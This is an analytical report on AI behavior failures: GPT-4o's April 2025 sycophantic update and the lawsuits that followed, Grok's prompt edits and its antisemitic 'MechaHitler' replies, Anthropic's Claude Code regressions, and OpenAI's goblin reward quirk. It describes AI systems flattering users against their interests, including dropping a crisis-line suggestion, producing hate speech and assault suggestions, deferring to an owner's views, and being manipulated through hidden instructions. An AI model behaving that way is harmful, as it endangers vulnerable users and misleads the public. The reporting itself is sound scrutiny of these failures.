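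These could be two descriptions of the same conversations. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and a complaint about gushing language could easily count as a complaint about tone. Both sides also have some reason to prefer their own version, since employees may like to have been right and a company looks better if the warning it overruled was vague. The Times's version seems somewhat more likely, because several employees supported it and it describes the fault precisely. If it is right, the testers had identified the problem well enough, and the people deciding on the launch gave the testers' judgment too little weight.

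### Why OpenAI had no test, and why it launched

Sycophancy was a well-known problem by 2025. According to the Times, a researcher wrote about "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law describes a 2023 Anthropic study in which preference models, which predict the answers people will like, often favored a convincing sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. OpenAI believes something quite similar went wrong with the GPT-4o update. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Goldman that OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy.

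OpenAI said that it had research projects on related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its process for releasing models. According to the Times, a sycophancy test was in development. OpenAI also said that people had used ChatGPT less often for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. This may be why excessive praise seemed like a matter of style. A developer named Tim Duffy had released a rough sycophancy test, syco-bench, by the time VentureBeat covered the rollback, so such a test was evidently not hard to make. A good one is harder because it has to distinguish supporting someone from agreeing with everything they say.

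OpenAI said its launch decision was a choice between good test results and the subjective impressions of a few testers. It relied on the test results because users who tried the model had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behavior block a release even when test results are good.

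The testers thought the model validated people too much, and no evaluation had measured that. Trusting measurements over hunches is usually sensible, but these measurements did not contradict the testers' hunch.

The Times also reports that HH had stood out partly because people came back to ChatGPT more often. OpenAI's post doesn't disclose this, though it mentions "usage patterns" in a general list of what an A/B test covers. The rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure by April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. A spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. They often do, but they can also show that someone has become dependent on it.

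### Was the restored version also sycophantic?

According to the Times, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the Times counts GG among them. The Times reports that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, instead identifies the restored model as a version from November 2024. The Times is more likely to be right, because OpenAI said it had gone back to the "previous" version, and it had released at least one other GPT-4o update since November, in January 2025.

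OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced behavior", which could be true even if GG still flattered people too much. Neither Altman's remark nor the Times's reporting includes a measurement, so it is hard to know how sycophantic GG was. Some signs suggest the trouble started before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. GG came out late that month, so some of these people may have been using an even older version.

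Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, said people were upset about HH because GPT-4o was "really, really bad" at being a sycophant. Its flattery was so crude that users noticed it within hours and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A version that flattered people more subtly would draw fewer complaints and could stay in use much longer. Adler had a related worry that a model trained against sycophancy might learn to avoid it only when it would be obvious. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model, with further updates, until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less validating model that some users found cold.

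### Harm to users and the lawsuits

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. The newspaper did not attribute these cases to HH, which was in general use for less than a week. The count also cannot show that ChatGPT caused the crises, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway. The content of the conversations is more worrying than the number of cases. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York, for example, that he was living in a computer simulation.

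Most of the lawsuits concern GPT-4o in general, and their dates often rule out the April update as a cause. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025) reports that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued in August 2025, died on April 11, almost two weeks before the rollout. That November, lawyers filed seven more suits, four of them over suicides. They allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", Fortune (2025) reports. This seems to refer to the original launch in May 2024. According to Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, Allan Brooks, one of the survivors, had used earlier versions of ChatGPT for months without incident and says the chatbot's tone changed with GPT-4o. He, too, is comparing GPT-4o with earlier models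 rather than comparing versions of GPT-4o.

A suit from June 2026 does name the April update. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), lawyers for the mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, allege that the update "dialed up" GPT-4o's sycophancy and deepened Alice's attachment to the model. Their first example is an April 21 reply in which ChatGPT took Alice's side against her girlfriend's mother. That was three days before the rollout, so the reply cannot show the update's effect unless Alice was in the small group that tried it early.

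Carrier died on July 2, about two months after the rollback, so her case offers little evidence about HH but could offer a lot about the versions that followed. The lawyers quote messages from her last days in which ChatGPT suggested a crisis line, she objected, and it dropped the suggestion and agreed that such lines could feel dangerous. If the quotations are accurate and fair to the whole conversation, ChatGPT was still agreeing with a user against her interests well after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

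The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also makes questionable use of OpenAI's first explanation. OpenAI said that GPT-4o "skewed towards responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but limited the statement to "this update". The complaint omits those words and presents the statement as an admission about the model in general. Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, uses the statement to support its claim that sycophancy was a designed feature of GPT-4o, according to PPC Land. Except for those about OpenAI's public statements, the complaint makes all its allegations "upon information and belief", which means the state believes them but does not claim to know them firsthand.

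Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarizes their argument that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections for younger users that many other AI products lack.

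The evidence about April 2025 supports the criticism that OpenAI chose a version people returned to more often despite its own testers' doubts about how it behaved, but not the broader claim that OpenAI designed the sycophancy deliberately. Jang said the sycophancy was unintentional, which is believable because OpenAI withdrew the update within days despite its good numbers. The plaintiffs may not need to prove intent, since Carrier's claims include negligence and strict product liability, under which a company can be responsible for a design defect it did not intend.

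## Grok in 2025: prompt changes followed by extremist replies

OpenAI had to replace a model to remove GPT-4o's flattery. xAI's failures with Grok in 2025 mostly involved instructions, which a company can add or withdraw much faster than it can replace a model. The best-known failures came from @grok, an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Users tag the account in a post and Grok replies publicly, often in under 450 characters (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025).

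### The edits of February and May

In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found that it had instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He blamed the employee, who had come from OpenAI, for not having "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and said that Musk had played no part. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

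The employee apparently saw Grok's answers about Musk and Trump as a defect, so the edit was a crude behavior fix. Removing the edit did not fully restore the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named the two men as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also using other controls, such as fine-tuning. Different search results could have had the same effect, since Grok draws on the web and X posts.

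The second edit came at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14. It directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service or how much a baseball player earned. When users objected, it apologized but often returned immediately to the subject. Because the prompt accompanied every request, an instruction about one topic could affect answers about any other.

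The next day Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, attributing it to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the edited prompt, which reportedly instructed Grok to distrust mainstream narratives in general. That wording came from Grok's own replies, so it is weak evidence, and xAI did not say whether the two episodes were connected. By May 21 Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

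xAI said that the May edit was unauthorized, and responded with three promises that became important in July. According to Engadget, it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without a review. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

### Musk's complaints and the prompt of July 6

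In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a correction. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) says that Grok's answer was accurate and that the same had been true since at least 2001. Musk had another reason to be annoyed with Grok, which had called him "the top misinformation spreader on X".

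Musk also planned to change Grok's training data. He said xAI would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors. On June 21 he asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, to use in training. Czopek found that the replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions of people. It is unclear whether xAI trained on any of them.

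On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". On Sunday, xAI added two lines to the public prompt, instructing Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were "well substantiated". Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, considered the new text more aggressive than a May version, which only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream media. Quiroz-Gutierrez, who reports Hansen's view in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025), dates the change to Monday rather than Sunday.

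These lines were clearly meant to fix Grok's behavior, whether or not the complaint behind them was valid. They may have been only part of the change. In *No, Grok, No*, a newsletter post written the day after the worst replies, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an X user who noticed that xAI had also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results.

The condition that claims be "well substantiated" did little to restrain Grok. During and around the holiday weekend, Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. It told another that claims about ideological bias in Hollywood were "substantiated by extensive critiques", then said that Jewish executives dominated the major studios and that critics linked this to progressive themes in films. Almost any claim has some source, and the prompt did not define which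 sources were good enough.

### The replies of July 8

Grok's replies became much more extreme on Tuesday, July 8. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it named that account, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say". The phrase comes from an antisemitic meme. NPR found what appeared to be the source video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods, and the woman seemed to have no connection with the troll account.

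When users asked Grok what it meant, it wrote that people with Ashkenazi Jewish surnames repeatedly appeared in left-wing activism. Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right social network Gab, celebrated the replies in a post. In the comments, a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", meaning Jews, and Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". It later wrote that Hitler would use camps. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and gave one user detailed suggestions for breaking into another user's home and sexually assaulting him.

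xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day. By the afternoon Grok had stopped posting text and was replying only with images, and then it stopped doing that too. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to the chatbot.

### Two explanations

The public prompt was an obvious possible cause because users could read its new lines, Musk had advertised a change, and the extremist replies followed two days later. Willison (2025) guessed that the lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims were the main cause. Grok's replies to users included the explanation that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters", but this could easily have come from posts on X.

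xAI offered a different explanation in a series of posts early on Saturday, July 12, as Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. A Dutch website, *groks instructies*, reproduces the main text. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI had updated some code that ran before a request reached the bot. The update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to what the model received. xAI then ran ablations and traced the behavior to three lines, none of which was among those added to the public prompt on July 6.

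| | Lines added to the public prompt | Old instructions that returned |
|---|---|---|
| Main wording at issue | Do not "shy away" from politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | "You are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"; reflect the post's tone, context and language; reply "just like a human" |
| In effect | From July 6 until xAI removed the line on politically incorrect claims on July 8 | From about 11 PM on July 7 to 3:13 PM on July 8, Pacific time |
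| How they got there | xAI added them deliberately | An update to other code added them by accident, according to xAI |
| Visible to the public at the time | Yes | No |
| Main evidence | Timing, and Grok's more partisan replies over the preceding days | xAI's ablations |

The timing supports xAI's account of the worst replies. The public lines had been in place for more than a day when the old instructions returned, and Grok praised Hitler after that. But Mowshowitz treats the replies about Democrats and Jewish executives as an earlier stage, and they already went in the direction Musk had asked for. Most plausibly, xAI's deliberate changes made Grok more partisan, and the old instructions then made its replies much worse.

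xAI's ablations don't rule this out. Suppose staff removed the line about offending people and the hateful replies stopped. That would show that the replies depended on the line, but they might also have depended on the public prompt, which was there the whole time. To separate the two, xAI would have needed to test each set of instructions alone and then both together. It said only that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments", without publishing results or describing the prompts it had compared.

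xAI's later decisions suggest that it did not consider the public line dangerous on its own, because it brought the line back within a week. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* notes that the prompt for Grok 4, the model that xAI released on July 9, still told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. This is weak evidence about the earlier failure, though, since the model had changed as well.

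The old instructions may have been earlier attempts to correct Grok. They told it to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", which closely resembles the May wording Hansen described. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the company had used the whole set before. If it had, something else must have changed by July for the same instructions to produce such extreme replies.

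### How matching a thread's tone spreads hate

Two of the three lines that xAI blamed were instructions about conversational style and had nothing to do with politics. Grok was supposed to understand a post's "tone, context and language" and reflect that in its response, and to reply like a human, keeping things engaging without repeating information from the original post. These are sensible goals for a bot on a social network, where stiff, repetitive replies are tiresome.

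A language model generates its reply from everything it receives, which for @grok includes xAI's instructions, the user's question and the posts it is answering. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post will usually produce something casual under a post about football, but where people are joking about Jewish surnames, following it means making another such joke. Because the bot is also told to sound human, it is less likely to use the detached voice in which chatbots normally object. It must not repeat the post either, so it has to add something new, and in a hateful conversation a new remark that fits the tone is likely to be hateful too.

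Each reply can then make the next one worse. Grok's answer becomes part of the thread, and when other users respond and tag the bot again, the model has more hateful text to match, including its own. xAI described the effect as reinforcing "any previously user-triggered leanings, including any hate speech in the same X thread". xAI also said the prompt lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and go along with threads when it should have refused.

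The Hitler reply fits this well. It appeared under a post by someone enjoying Grok's antisemitism, in answer to a question that already treated Jews as a problem to solve. The instructions would only have had to make agreement with the thread more important than whatever normally stops a chatbot from praising Hitler, and none of them had to mention Jews or Nazis to do that.

### Replies that seemed unprompted

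The first "every damn time" reply is harder to explain. The user had asked who the woman was, and Grok drew attention to her surname. Another old instruction required Grok to mention any news or backstory related to a post, which could explain why it mentioned the floods but not why it used the meme. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. If Grok was only copying the posts around it, it should not have introduced antisemitism into conversations that had none.

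Screenshots are poor evidence of what Grok was responding to. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of xAI, points out that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a reply that looks spontaneous may have been prompted by hidden text. NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded the bot into recommending a second Holocaust. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated".

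That explanation probably covers many of the replies, but it understates Grok's role. A user who asks for the name of a woman in a picture is not manipulating anyone. Even if the surrounding posts were hostile, Grok added the antisemitic connection itself, which it could do only because the model had learned the meme and would use it.

### Was the underlying model at fault?

The programmer Ian Bicking thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt. He argued that a small change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism, and that if it could do so to Grok, xAI must have taken a much looser approach to safety. Willison called this an astute point. Mowshowitz similarly said he was "very confident" that adding the public line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything like this.

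Neither Bicking nor Mowshowitz reports testing this, and both wrote before xAI disclosed the old instructions. Three lines about matching tone and not fearing offense influence a model more than one line about substantiated claims. But the argument still holds fairly well. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests so that a bad instruction alone won't cause a disaster, and developers routinely tell chatbots to be blunt or to sound like the user.

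Mowshowitz thought fine-tuning was the most likely cause, with the prompt changes contributing. Musk had talked about retraining Grok on politically incorrect material, and some experiments have found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can cause bad behavior more broadly. Jeremy Blackburn and Alex Mahadevan, two experts Czopek consulted, also pointed to how xAI had aligned or trained the model, and Mahadevan noted that its training data included X posts. None of them had access to xAI's records.

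xAI rejected this explanation in August. In a letter to members of Congress, obtained by Jewish Insider, its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the incident "a bug, plain and simple". The letter said that xAI had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning in this incident, and that the fault lay only in the layer connecting the model to X. One observation supports Lim. According to Mowshowitz, all reports at the time were that Grok's private version had behaved normally while the public bot was praising Hitler. If both used the same model, something specific to the public bot must have set off the replies.

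The model itself may have been flawed even though the trigger was in the bot's instructions. The House members who wrote to xAI in July asked why a reasonable observer should not conclude that the replies reflected biases in the model's training data and weights. Lim's claim that the underlying model "remained unaffected throughout" does not resolve this, because an unchanged model could have been too easy to push into hate speech all along.

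Musk came close to admitting this on July 12, the day xAI apologized. In a post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a left-wing chatbot and "mechahitler". He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying model that xAI builds its products on. He said the next version should be much better.

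Musk's diagnosis was slanted. He also complained that the internet contained far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense, and by "garbage" he presumably meant both. Still, he had the best access to xAI's engineers, and he was saying that prompts could not produce the behavior he wanted from this model. That fits Bicking's criticism better than Lim's description of an isolated bug. The old instructions probably triggered the replies, and weak post-training probably allowed them to become so extreme.

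### The May promises in July

xAI kept its promise to publish prompts, up to a point. Journalists and programmers could quote the July 6 additions almost immediately, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on them appeared on the morning of July 8, before xAI had switched off the bot. Yet the instructions that xAI later blamed were not in the published files.

xAI said that it tests a new model before connecting it to @grok, then tests the combination, including the bot's special prompt, against the range of personalities found on X. Lim said it carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update. Neither account explains how an update that changed the bot's instructions got past those tests, or whether xAI ran them on it at all. Senators and other lawmakers also sought an explanation. A list published by Senator Hickenlooper's office included questions about which of the checks promised in May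 the company had put in place, and whether it had followed a different process for the July 4 update.

xAI's monitoring was too slow. The faulty code went live at 11 PM, when a round-the-clock team should be most useful. xAI said it noticed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8" and began investigating at once, but it did not disable the bot until 3:13 PM. Even if staff noticed the replies as late as noon, the bot could keep posting for another three hours. xAI could have turned the bot off first and then looked for the lines that caused the replies.

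After the shutdown, xAI deleted the old instructions, reran the posts and threads that had set off the replies, and promised more monitoring and further checks before release. Within days of the incident, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract for a government version of Grok. A group of House Democrats asked whether Musk could alter that version's answers on his own.

### The surname problem and the mid-July patches

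Grok 4 soon repeated part of the July 8 failure for a different reason. According to xAI's July 15 explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so it searched the internet when users asked for one. Some of those searches found the viral posts about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and the model gave that as its name.

The old instructions were gone by then, but Grok could now find the publicity they had caused when it searched for information about itself. A rollback cannot remove that publicity, because the company does not control the web pages that a model searches. Any chatbot that looks up its own identity could have the same problem after a scandal.

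xAI reported a related problem with questions such as "What do you think?" Grok 4 reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that as a product of xAI it should find out what the company or Musk had said. Willison had already watched it search X for Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Palestine. Here the model seems to have inferred from its own identity whose views it ought to hold.

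xAI patched both problems in the prompt. One new line told Grok that its responses must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok, Musk or xAI. Another told the model not to trust outside sources when a user asked about Grok itself, such as who it was or what it preferred, and to avoid searching in these cases. xAI later added "even when asked".

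The second patch would stop Grok from finding the meme, but it would also discourage Grok from searching when a user asks what newspapers have reported about its behavior, a question it cannot answer well from its own knowledge. xAI seems to have regarded at least some of these patches as temporary. The Decoder (2025) found a note in the prompt on July 13 that deferring to Musk's views was not the policy xAI wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

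### How prompt versions changed political answers

The New York Times later tested how xAI's prompt changes had affected Grok's politics. Reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. They repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had used at different times to compare the answers. They examined thousands of answers, according to WUSF (2025).

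This is much better evidence than a collection of viral posts, because the reporters asked the same questions each time and had not picked them for being likely to embarrass xAI. If they also used the same model throughout, the differences between versions came from the prompts.

One test used the question that had provoked Musk in June. With the prompt from May 16, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, saying it lacked "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it said that data suggested the left had been associated with more violent incidents. If NPR is right about the record, xAI's correction replaced a cautious non-answer with a false answer on the subject of the complaint. In that case the fix failed, and this failure is better documented than the July 8 replies, although it did far less damage.

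According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, xAI's first update after the antisemitic replies moved Grok's answers significantly to the left, and a reversal followed within days. Asked how many genders there are, the July 8 version answered "potentially infinite". On July 11 xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and that version answered that there were two and called the idea of infinite genders "subjective fluff". On July 15 the company restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

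By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok to the right on more than half the questions. The shift was strongest on government and the economy. Answers on social issues such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left and, according to heise online, had moved further left over the whole period. So general instructions to distrust the media or be politically incorrect moved Grok's politics unevenly, which fits Musk's complaint about the limits of the system prompt.

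The Times also tested a business version of Grok that ran without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that the rightward slant on X came largely from the prompts. The test is weaker evidence of what caused the July 8 replies, because the model answered survey questions on their own rather than replying within a hateful thread.

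Some of Grok's new answers closely matched Musk's views. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Its new answer was "low fertility rates", one of his best-known concerns. The question is a matter of opinion, so neither answer is simply wrong. If xAI was also rewriting Grok's instructions whenever Musk disliked an answer, telling Grok to ignore his stated beliefs would not make it independent of him.

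## Two post-mortems from 2026: Claude Code's length limit and ChatGPT's goblins

xAI said it had run ablations on Grok's instructions but published none of the results. In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published more informative post-mortems about two failures that did far less harm. Anthropic explained on April 23 why Claude Code had seemed to get worse since early March. Six days later, OpenAI explained why its models kept mentioning goblins.

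### Less reasoning by default

Claude writes out some reasoning before it answers, and an effort setting controls roughly how much. When Anthropic brought its Opus 4.6 model to Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

Anthropic had found in tests that the model did slightly worse at medium effort but was much faster on most tasks. It thought the speed was worth it and explained the change in a message inside the program. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. On April 7 it restored high effort, and it later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

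The tests did not miss anything obvious, but a slightly lower average can hide a larger loss on the hardest tasks, which may matter most to professional programmers. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted "to perform complex engineering". Anthropic did not publish its results by difficulty, so it is only a guess that the average hid such a loss in this case.

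### A bug that deleted earlier reasoning

A language model retains nothing between requests, so Claude Code sends it the conversation so far with each new message. This normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, which records why it made its previous edits. Anthropic caches recently processed text to make repeated requests cheaper, but clears the cache after a period of inactivity, which makes the next message expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. If a user left a session containing 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) idle for an hour, the next message could use up a significant part of their allowance.

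On March 26 Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by having the software delete older reasoning once after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made it delete older reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of its reasons for what it was doing, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast.

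This was a software bug in an efficiency change, not a behavior fix. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Idle sessions, which Anthropic described as a corner case, are routine for some users. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the post-mortem, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

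### The length limit

Opus 4.7 came out on April 16 and was noticeably wordier than Opus 4.6. Anthropic said the extra words made the model smarter on hard problems. The company tried to limit the length partly through training and product design, and partly by adding a line to Claude Code's system prompt instructing the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to "keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail".

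A tool call is a step in which the model uses another program, for example to open a file or run a test. Between calls, the model often writes down what it has found and what it plans to do next. The user can read this text, and the model receives it again at later steps. A 25-word limit gives the model less room to work something out or notice a mistake. This may be why the limit did harm, but Anthropic did not explain the harm or say which half of the line caused it. As worded, the exception for tasks that need more detail applied only to the final response.

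Anthropic started adapting Claude Code to Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the release. The limit passed every evaluation the company ran in those weeks. Staff found the 3% drop only because they were investigating the older complaints. They ran ablations on the system prompt with a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. InfoQ calls this a 3% drop in quality, which is a little too general for a result from one evaluation.

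Anthropic blamed its choice of evaluations, but a drop this small is also easy to miss in the right evaluation. Suppose that a model completes 70% of tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one, and that staff try each prompt on a separate set of 500 tasks. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 500) ≈ 0.029

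That is about 3 percentage points, as large as the drop itself. Staff can reduce the noise by using the same tasks for both prompts or by running thousands of them. An individual programmer has no realistic chance of noticing a 3% drop over a few dozen tasks.

Anthropic wrote the limit to curb Opus 4.7's wordiness but also applied it to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 then did worse on the evaluation because of a correction meant for another model. Anthropic said the limit had done harm "in combination with other prompt changes", which it did not list. If the combination mattered, testing the limit alone could have shown no problem. Anthropic has since promised broader tests for every change to this prompt.

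InfoQ also describes a Reddit user who found that the prompt contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had withdrawn the length limit. The phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", are not from the limit, so Anthropic may have removed that line and kept others. The user wrote a script to counteract the instructions and reported better results. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is one person's impression of the effect of different wording.

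### Why users saw one long decline

| Change | Purpose | In effect in 2026 | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | Shorter waits | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 who kept the default |
| Deleting old reasoning | Cheaper, faster return to idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Users of the same models who returned to a session after more than an hour |
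| Length limit | Less wordy output | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

From March 26 to April 7, two of these problems existed at once, but many users had only one of them. Users who had set the effort to high and often returned to old sessions would have found Claude forgetful, while those who kept the default and started a new session for every task would have found it less careful. When they compared notes online, they were describing different faults in what looked like the same product. Anthropic could not reproduce the faults at first.

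InfoQ's headline describes all three changes as overlapping, but by Anthropic's dates none of them was in effect from April 10 to April 16. The complaints may have continued through the gap partly because people keep distrusting a tool for a while after it is fixed.

At the time, many people suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to save money or to free up computing power for Mythos, a more powerful model it was testing. Axios also mentioned habituation, meaning that users had grown used to the tool and started noticing its flaws. That explanation was reasonable, because such complaints are common. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, and that OpenAI denied making significant changes.

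Anthropic's early answers to the complaints did not help. When Axios asked about them, the company referred it to a March 6 post in which Cherny explained how to change the effort setting. The Axios article, published on April 16, does not mention that Anthropic had already restored high effort and fixed the caching bug. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" and several said they had canceled their subscriptions.

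The suspicion about computing power is understandable. All three changes would have reduced the computing needed for a typical task if they had worked as designed, and Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. But users had also complained about long waits and about using up their allowances, so Anthropic had good reasons to make such changes even if it had enough computing power. Anthropic denies ever intentionally degrading its models, and the post-mortem doesn't show how much cost mattered.

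Outside estimates of the damage vary widely. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, another security company, found little change. Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, is more informative about what changed. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing files first. This shift is consistent with both lower effort and lost reasoning, and the audit cannot separate their effects.

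Anthropic published a figure only for the length limit, which was in effect too briefly to explain many of the complaints.

### A reward for creature metaphors

The goblins came from a new feature, not a fix. ChatGPT let users choose among several personalities, including "Nerdy". In its system prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful mentor and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also trained its models to adopt this personality, with a reward that gave higher scores to suitably nerdy answers. Neither the published part of the prompt nor the purpose of the reward had anything to do with goblins.

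OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. It did not publish the underlying rates, which may have been tiny. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist interviewed by Northeastern University (2026), said AI companies have limited capacity for testing and very long, complicated processes, which may be why OpenAI let the oddity wait.

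By March 2026, when GPT-5.4 came out, some users were complaining that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT wouldn’t stop talking about ‘goblins’* gives examples, including a coding answer that warned about an unattended "performance goblin". The repetition was harmless, but tiresome in professional work.

OpenAI then looked at which users were seeing mentions of goblins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses. The personality's playful system prompt could explain some of this difference, but OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening the habit, because mentions had increased from one model to the next.

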